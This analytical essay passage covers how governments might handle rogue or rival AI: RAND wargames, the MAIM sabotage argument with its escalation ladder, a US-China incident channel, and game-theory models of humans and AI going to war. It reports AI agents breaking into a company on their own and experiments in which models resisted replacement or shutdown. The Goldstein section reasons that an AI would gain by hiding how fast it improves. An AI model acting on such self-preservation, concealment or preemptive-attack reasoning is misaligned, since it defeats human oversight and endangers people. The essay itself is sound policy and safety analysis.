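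Gruetzemacher also hopes that credible shutdown plans would deter an AI from trying to take control. This is the most speculative part of his case. An AI that expected people to be able to stop it might give up, but it might also hide for longer or spread more widely before doing anything noticeable. If shutdowns were less disruptive, leaders could also become too willing to order one in response to a false alarm, or against protesters, as in Egypt.

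Protection would be worthwhile even if no rogue AI ever appeared. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life because companies are adding unpredictable agents to already complicated systems. He argues that a country that adopts advanced AI later but loses less to accidents could overtake an earlier adopter. Governments that want to win a race may find this argument more persuasive than a warning about catastrophe. The same backups would have helped during the American outages of November 2026.

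## When the new AI belongs to a rival state

American officials may consider who owns a powerful new AI before they consider what it does. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline over the risk that foreign intelligence services would use them. A month later OpenAI's agents broke into an American company on their own, and no published account describes an order to stop them. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also emphasised ownership, saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

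Governments have good reasons to ask early who owns a new AI. The US government can threaten an American company with prosecution or ask an ally to put pressure on a company of its own, but it has no similar leverage over a laboratory in Beijing. A Chinese AI might also be acting on its government's orders, which nobody suspected of OpenAI's agents. The remaining US options are spying, sabotage, catching up, or making a deal with the Chinese government.

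Asking whose AI it is can also mislead. *Red Kraken*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which members of two House committees faced a Chinese AI cyber agent during a crisis over Taiwan. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its own agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in.

### Cyber Surprise and Two Moonshots

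In RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, part of the same series as Robot Insurgency, people playing senior American officials faced a Chinese AI with superior cyber abilities. Over six runs, they favoured acquiring or disrupting the system, and building an American equivalent.

These aims partly conflict. Stealing a model's weights requires undetected access to the network that holds them, and attacking that network would probably alert the Chinese and end the access. A stolen copy would give the United States the same abilities and a chance to look for weaknesses. But some players suspected that the AI might be outside its operators' control, in which case the Americans might be unable to control their copy either. Building an equivalent at home avoids this risk but takes longer.

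In the Two Moonshots scenario, also run six times, the Chinese AI did not exist yet (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). In the first turn, players read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, they learned that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI, and that it wanted direct government support.

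Players had to decide whether to believe either claim. A plan to reach AGI in a year is poor evidence that anybody can do it, and a company asking for public support has a reason to exaggerate. Players therefore wanted the government to be able to track frontier AI independently, both at home and abroad. They also wanted it to be able to judge quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead. To speed up American AI development, they often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules, and looked for ways to give laboratories sensitive or even classified data.

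Players who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Two officials could therefore accept the same intelligence report and recommend opposite policies, so a real government's response might depend heavily on which officials were involved.

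| Exercise | Whose AI | What players wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Nobody's | Attack the agents, shut down infected machines, open a back channel to China |
| Cyber Surprise | China's | Acquire or disrupt it, and build an equivalent |
| Two Moonshots | A planned Chinese AGI, then an American company's | Check the claims, then either speed up or seek an understanding with China |

The scenarios differ in more than ownership, so this is not a controlled comparison. Robot Insurgency began with 26 deaths, while Two Moonshots began with an intelligence report. Still, it makes sense that players would want to possess a rival's AI. They could use it for the same purpose its owner did, whereas nobody knew what the ownerless agents were for.

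### The argument that states would sabotage each other

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would try to stop a rival's most ambitious AI project before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

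"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states have a reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the rival loses control of its AI, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain a "strategic monopoly", enough power to dictate terms even to countries with nuclear weapons. Other states have a reason to intervene either way, so the paper concludes that a government that understands this should expect sabotage and should not start the race.

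A rival would begin by finding out what the project was doing, and could then climb an escalation ladder:

1. Spy on the developer's messages, staff devices and buildings.
2. Sabotage the project covertly, for example by degrading a training run or making its chips fail more often.
3. Attack openly by computer, deleting code or disrupting data centres and the power plants that supply them.
4. Attack data centres or their power plants physically.
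5. Widen the conflict, by attacking many data centres or threatening targets unrelated to AI.

The threat deters only if the other side knows about it and cannot easily defend itself. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody misreads a limited cyberattack as the start of a war. They consider defence impractical. They write that a data centre above ground cannot be protected against hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and cost as much as several hundred billion dollars in total. A rival could use the extra years to sabotage the construction.

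They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary because hacking is much easier. A single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects. Training runs also go wrong for innocent reasons, so sabotage can pass for an accident. But covert sabotage is a poor deterrent, because a laboratory that blames a bug will fix it and carry on. A government that wants to deter its rival must eventually reveal that it was responsible.

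### Whether the threat would keep the peace

MAIM works only if states can see one another's progress. Satellite photographs can show a large data centre but not what it is training. Even OpenAI needed a week and some luck to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A foreign intelligence service could easily miss a dangerous project or mistake a harmless one for a dangerous one.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections rather than rely on spies alone. An AI inspector might examine a facility's code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was building a new destabilising model, without revealing trade secrets. They admit this is speculative. The host would have to trust that the inspector was not a spying tool, and the other side would have to trust that the inspector had seen every facility.

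It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues are especially worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. But a laboratory can hand over its research gradually, so there may be no single event as conspicuous as a nuclear test. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states distinguish destabilising projects from everyday AI services, but they also list defining thresholds and watching rivals among the "wicked problems" that have no lasting technical solution. The players in Two Moonshots could not easily tell whether a claim of AGI was true, so they would have struggled to enforce such a threshold.

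Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state should expect sabotage if even one rival considers its AI project an unacceptable risk. In practice, the most nervous nuclear power could set the limit on AI development for every state, and its fear might be based on faulty intelligence about its rivals.

The risk of war would grow if hacking stopped working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that large, state-backed AI projects might become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. Only the threat of missiles would then remain, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. They also propose putting the data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

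It is easier to imagine states agreeing not to fortify their data centres than agreeing to remain easy to hack. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect model weights from terrorists, and many of the same precautions would keep out a foreign government. They could reply that a major power's spies will always get further than terrorists can. That may be true, but the deterrent would then depend on laboratories being secure enough to stop terrorists but not foreign spies.

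*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states may end up by default in a standoff based on sabotage (MAIM), but leaves open how likely or stable this would be. The paper adds that, with some changes, the standoff would resemble a global off switch, with countries closely monitoring one another and keeping the ability to stop dangerous work. This version seems safer because an agreed shutdown is much less likely than a secret attack to start a war, but it would require states to trust one another, which MAIM is supposed to make unnecessary.

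Sabotage is of limited use against an AI that already exists. Wrecking a data centre can ruin a training run, but a finished model may have copies elsewhere, and an unexpected ability may appear only after training has ended. MAIM is therefore better suited to an ambitious project that intelligence agencies see coming than to an AI that emerges unexpectedly.

Governments could also prepare for the consequences of a rival's success. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, by making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. This strategy requires no agreement on how close China is to AGI, and it gives China less reason to fear an attack. It would probably not satisfy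 officials who believe the first country to reach AGI will win everything.

### What China has published about loss of control

Chinese leaders have warned about losing control of AI for several years. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to always remain under human control. Xi Jinping said something similar in Washington in September 2026, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports. He repeated it to President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November and added that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

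China's cybersecurity standards committee went into more detail in the AI Safety Governance Framework it published in September 2024. The framework lists a future risk that AI could obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from people. This resembles the ownerless AI in RAND's exercise. A second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and called for people to make the final decision at critical stages. It also uses the term for losing control of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, so "loss of control" in a Chinese document does not always mean an AI escaping human control. Neither version is legally binding.

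China also covers AI security in the national emergency plan it revised in early 2025. That April, Xi told a Politburo study session that China needed systems for monitoring AI, giving early warning of risks and responding to emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* describes how Chinese authorities were extending their usual sequence of prevention, warning, response and recovery to AI, but the practical arrangements for prevention and warning were still being developed in 2025.

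These documents are better evidence of what Chinese officials worry about than of what they would do. China's leaders have more power over domestic companies than their American counterparts do, and could probably order a shutdown with less legal argument. It is harder to say whether they would tell Washington that a Chinese system had escaped. Disclosure would expose a weakness to a rival and perhaps provoke the sabotage that MAIM predicts.

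### The channel announced in September 2026

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The Chinese side described these exchanges as candid and constructive (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). American officials announced plans for an incident line before the presidents met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On 25 September the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to a channel for AI incidents. It also announced a regular dialogue, with the next high-level exchange due by November (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026).

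The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed both. It said the dialogue was "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House described it similarly but called the technology "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed on this term. The Chinese government continued to write "AI".

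Bessent gave the fullest American explanation of the dialogue on 10 November, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. Xi's public remarks emphasized keeping AI under human control more. These aims are compatible, but a government mainly concerned about misunderstandings might report only incidents that affect the other country, while one concerned about control would also want to hear about an AI that had escaped within the other country.

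Neither government had publicly defined an "incident" before the November summit. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk, but considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

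Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. This goes beyond the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the remarks AsiaOne reports, Bessent mentioned neither the incident channel nor a separate session of the dialogue. It was therefore unclear in early December whether officials had met as planned outside the summit, or whether either side had ever used the channel.

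Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new restrictions among the tests of the détente.

A separate military group on crisis communication held its first meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. China suspended an earlier military line with the US in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but used it little. An AI channel could fail in the same way, since either government may stop answering in protest just when talking would be most useful.

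### When a rogue AI looks like an attack

The channel would matter most if one country's AI strayed into the other's important systems. An American company's agent, for example, might break into a Chinese power company's network while trying to finish a task. Investigators in China would see traffic from American servers and signs of a skilled intruder. They would have little reason to suspect an accident, especially if they believed the US government was preparing to sabotage Chinese data centres. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote after the OpenAI incidents that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

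A simple denial would do little to convince China, because a guilty government would also deny it. American officials could be more convincing by naming the company, sending some of the agent's records and saying exactly when the company would switch it off. If the intrusion then stopped at that moment, the Chinese would know that someone on the American side controlled the agent and was willing to stop it. They still could not be sure that the intrusion had begun by accident, because a state could pass off a deliberate attack as the work of a rogue AI. It would be more tempted to do so if the excuse had worked before. Even with that doubt, China would have less reason to retaliate while the talks continued.

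Nobody could offer to switch off an AI that had no owner. But the sides could tell each other what it was doing on their own networks, which would help with the attribution dilemma that RAND's players faced.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union contains a useful definition of an incident. Each country had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could risk nuclear war. Including "unexplained" incidents allows a government to call before it knows what happened. If an AI channel were limited to confirmed rogue systems, governments would not use it in the first days of a crisis, when officials are most likely to misjudge an intrusion.

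Governments also need to know what their own companies' agents are doing. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion. If the server had been Chinese, American diplomats could have spent most of that time sincerely denying that any American system was involved. After the company's report, Chinese officials would have had good reason to doubt the next denial. Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Regular calls about small incidents would help build that habit and show each side how quickly the other finds out what its own companies have done.

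## Whether a state and an AI would strike first, and the proposal to give AI rights

Two governments that fear each other's AI can talk and sign agreements, but an AI with goals of its own has no legal standing to agree to anything, because the law treats it as its developer's property. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, use game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) to ask whether people and such an AI would fight. They expect a fight by default, and propose giving AI systems some of the rights companies have, to make a fight less likely.

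### Why each side would attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider an AGI that can anticipate what people will do and whose goals partly conflict with theirs. It has "moderate power", meaning that people cannot reliably control it but it could not defeat them without serious risk to itself. Salib and Goldstein consider current systems too weak to qualify. Their argument does not require the AI to be conscious, only to behave as if it is pursuing goals.

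Under present law, the company that owns such an AI may retrain or delete it at any time. The company has a strong reason to do so, because an AI that shares 80 percent of its owner's goals is worth much more than one that shares 40 percent. If the AI resisted, the police and other officials would side with the company, so the AI would have reason to treat the state as an opponent too. Salib and Goldstein call this the "state of nature", the philosophers' term for life without a government.

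In their model, each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. For people this includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, so a government that issued a permanent shutdown order would be attacking. The payoffs are invented:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
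| AI ignores humans | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same reasoning applies to the humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

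The result depends on fighting back being better than being a passive victim. If mutual war left each side with minus 1,000, a side sure that the other would attack would do better to give in. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The table therefore shows how two rational sides could end up at war, but it is weak evidence that they would.

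### Why threats and a right to exist may not help

Salib and Goldstein think a legislature would achieve little by threatening a misbehaving AI with penalties, because an AI that already expects people to delete it has nothing more to lose.

It could also give the AI a right not to be deleted, while letting the company decide what work it does. In the model, such a right could move 1,500 from the humans to an AI that obeys them. The AI would then get 1,500, more than the 1,000 it gets from a war, and the humans would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they get by ignoring it. But this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000.

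The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise. People give something up whenever they respect a right of this kind, so they would be tempted to withdraw it later.

### How trade is supposed to make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein propose three rights instead: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue for harm. They have ordinary deals in mind, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time it can use as it likes. They do not expect the two sides to sign a contract not to fight, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Without property rights, anyone could take the AI's earnings, and without the right to sue, people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted bad terms.

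Each deal in the model is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can keep trading, whereas a successful attack ends the game. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value people usually give to later gains, and say that including it would generally just require more deals. This is too optimistic. If each deal is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, so trade is never worth more than an attack. An AI that saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of being shut down between deals would be in roughly this position. Very frequent trading would help, because less can go wrong between deals.

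Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they would, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour should still pay an accountant $300, because her half-hour is worth $500. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the work better itself. But if it were short of energy, which people also need, it might do better to take their supply.

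Even if trade is worth more than war, peace is not certain, because either side still does best by attacking first if it expects an attack. Rights would help partly by showing that people intended to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein propose granting them early, before the AI is dangerous. People could still simply take the AI's labour at that point, so giving some of it up would make their intention more believable.

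Evidence from human conflicts gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. However, Germany and Russia traded heavily before they went to war in 1914.

### Fearon's theory of war

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* starts from the fact that most conflicts never become wars. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in 1995. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should be a peaceful division that both prefer. For example, if each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of the resources, each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so any split that gives each side more than that is better for both.

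Fearon gave two main reasons why rational sides might fight anyway. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and may gain by bluffing. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal but one cannot trust the other to keep it.

Goldstein expects both problems to be unusually bad with an AI. Nobody can work out an AI's chance of winning a war from its test scores, and nobody has fought such a war. Developers cannot fully explain how their systems reach decisions. Officials might also be overconfident, because they are used to thinking of AI as an obedient tool.

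Disagreement about the AI's chance of winning can rule out a deal. Suppose that each side would lose a tenth of the prize by fighting, and that the state puts the AI's chance of winning at 20 percent while the AI puts it at 60 percent. The state will accept no less than 0.7 of the prize, and the AI no less than 0.5. These shares add up to 1.2, so no division of the prize would satisfy both.

The commitment problem arises because AI systems keep improving, sometimes suddenly. A state that expects to be weaker later has a reason for a preventive attack, meaning an attack made now because the opponent is expected to be stronger later. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor. (*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to rival states, where the same fear could motivate sabotage.)

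An off switch creates its own commitment problem. Accepting one would weaken an AI in every later dispute, so Goldstein thinks compromise over it would be unusually difficult. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that preventive wars, attacks made to gain the advantage of striking first, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power share a common mechanism, in which a large and rapid shift in power can make a peaceful deal impossible to keep.

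### When the state would attack: an example

Suppose the AI would win a fight with probability 0.2 now and 0.6 in a year. The winner takes a prize worth 1, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

1. If the state attacks now, it wins with probability 0.8 and pays 0.1, so it can expect 0.7.
2. If it waits, the AI can expect 0.6 minus 0.1, or 0.5, from a fight next year. It will reject any settlement that gives it less.
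3. The most the state can keep next year is therefore 0.5.
4. Since 0.7 is more than 0.5, the state attacks now.

Both sides would be better off with a permanent split of 0.75 for the state and 0.25 for the AI than with a fight now, from which the AI can expect only 0.1. But in a year the AI could threaten to fight unless it got 0.5, and it cannot commit today to not making that threat.

More generally, let *p* be the AI's chance of winning now and *q* its chance later, and let *s* and *a* be the losses that fighting would cause the state and the AI, whoever wins. An attack now is worth 1 − *p* − *s* to the state, and the best later settlement is worth 1 − *q* + *a*. The state therefore attacks when the shift in power, *q* − *p*, is greater than the two sides' combined losses, *s* + *a*. Here the shift is 0.4 and the combined losses are 0.2.

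| Case | Attack now | Wait and settle | The state's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.70 | 0.50 | Attack |
| Fighting costs each side 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Wait |
| The AI's chance rises only to 0.35 in the year | 0.70 | 0.75 | Wait |

In the third case, power shifts more slowly, which makes an attack less likely because the two sides settle before the AI has gained much. If they settled only after the AI's chance of winning a war had reached 0.6, however long that took, the state would foresee the result and still attack. The state would have less reason to attack if the two sides divided resources every year, because it could take a larger share while it was stronger. Goldstein notes Fearon's later argument that rational sides may be able to avoid war when power shifts gradually, and considers sudden jumps in ability among the most dangerous developments.

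The AI in this example has no reason to strike first unless it expects an attack and would gain by moving before the state. Its position improves if it waits, so it would do better to hide how fast it is improving.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the AI is worth nothing to the state while the state waits, but the US government relied on Mythos in the same months that it restricted the model. Any benefit that an attack would destroy adds to the state's losses from attacking. In the original example, a benefit of more than 0.2 would make the state wait. Only benefits that the state could not get from another model count, though, so this may protect the single best system and few others.

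Officials also have to expect the shift. If they think the AI may not improve at all, waiting looks better, because they could keep up to 0.9 of the prize by settling with an AI that stayed weak. With the original numbers, they should attack only if they think the jump to 0.6 is more than 50 percent likely. Since abilities can appear suddenly, they may not be that confident until the jump has happened.

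A state is also made up of people with different judgments and interests. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, players who read the same intelligence recommended opposite policies. *The Puzzle of War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds irrational leaders to Fearon's causes of war. Goldstein worries that politicians might attack AI systems to distract voters from lost jobs. The company that owns the AI also has its own interests. Salib and Goldstein point out that it gets the benefit of shutting down a disobedient system, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

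The AI may not be a single mind. Salib and Goldstein think copies with identical goals could act as one if they could coordinate. The Hugging Face break-in gives mixed evidence on this, since many of the agents on the shared message board did not join the attack. A deal with some copies might not bind the rest, and an attack might miss some of them. Goldstein suggests varying the designs of AI systems to make it harder for them to combine against people, but this would also make it harder to find one that could negotiate for the others.

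Finally, the AI's goals may not be stable. A developer can retrain it or replace it with a successor that has different goals and no reason to keep the old one's promises. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments from around the end of 2024 in which models told they would be replaced sometimes tried to disable oversight or copy themselves elsewhere. In later tests, some models also interfered with a shutdown to finish a task, though the results varied widely with the model and its instructions. These findings are some evidence that an AI might resist being replaced or shut down, but they do not show that any system has the lasting goals the theory requires.

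### Whether rights would make the AI more dangerous

*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post responding to Salib and Goldstein's model, says there is almost no other formal work on conflict between people and AGI. Salib and Goldstein raise several of the main objections themselves. The one they take most seriously is that an AI could use its earnings to buy computing power, weapons or political influence.

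They reply that rights would make little difference to a weak AI, which people could still control, or to an overwhelmingly powerful one, which would not need to trade. For an AI in between, war is almost certain in their model if the AI has no rights, so rights can only make war less likely. They admit that rights could make a war worse by delaying it until the AI was too strong to defeat.

To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI would not be allowed to improve its own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence, and it might have to keep records of how it used its computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. The two would also deny AI systems a general right to copy themselves or to keep their activities private. They recommend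 better human defences, including an off switch, which would deter an attack even if the switch worked only some of the time.

The duties are sensible, but the main reply depends on war being nearly certain without rights. If the chance of war is small, giving an AI money and legal protection could create a new danger. Rights could also lead the state to attack. In the original example, trade worth 0.25 to the state would persuade it to wait. But if the AI's earnings would raise its later chance of winning to 0.9, the state could keep only 0.2 in a settlement. Adding the gains from trade would bring that to 0.45, which is less than the 0.7 it would get by attacking now. Rights therefore make peace more likely only if the gains from trade outweigh the AI's extra power.

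Another objection is that people could not easily take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein think people could, because after a frightening incident most would agree that sharing the world with such systems was no longer safe. This reply weakens another part of their case, because an AI has less reason to rely on rights that people can withdraw after one bad incident, especially if a different AI might cause it.

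A sceptic might also say that law is irrelevant between two powers that can destroy each other. Salib and Goldstein answer that judges, police and companies mostly follow the law, so changing it would change how people treat an AI. This is convincing for everyday business but less so in an emergency, when a government may seize property first and argue in court later.

### What a government would have to do

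A government could offer an AI legal standing without negotiating with it directly. The legislature would let AI systems own property and make contracts, and the courts would enforce those contracts. Salib and Goldstein want these rights granted as soon as AI systems can use them to their own advantage, and before the first moderately powerful AI arrives. Some current systems would bargain badly; Salib and Goldstein cite a customer who talked a company's chatbot into an 80 percent discount on an £8,000 order.

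Goldstein also proposes measuring AI abilities better and limiting how fast they grow, which would reduce both of Fearon's problems. More ambitiously, he suggests making AI systems citizens of democratic countries, or giving them a territory such as Antarctica. A territory would have a border that both sides could recognise, whereas today an attack on an AI's data centre might mean an attack on a human city.

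An ownerless AI would be the hardest to bring under such an arrangement. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a way to communicate with the agents, but an AI that came forward to open a bank account or bring a lawsuit might reveal where it was running. It would have to trust the state before it had seen the state keep its word. An AI in a company's data centre would risk less by coming forward, since the authorities already know where it is. But the government could shut it down fairly easily, and so would have less reason to offer it anything.
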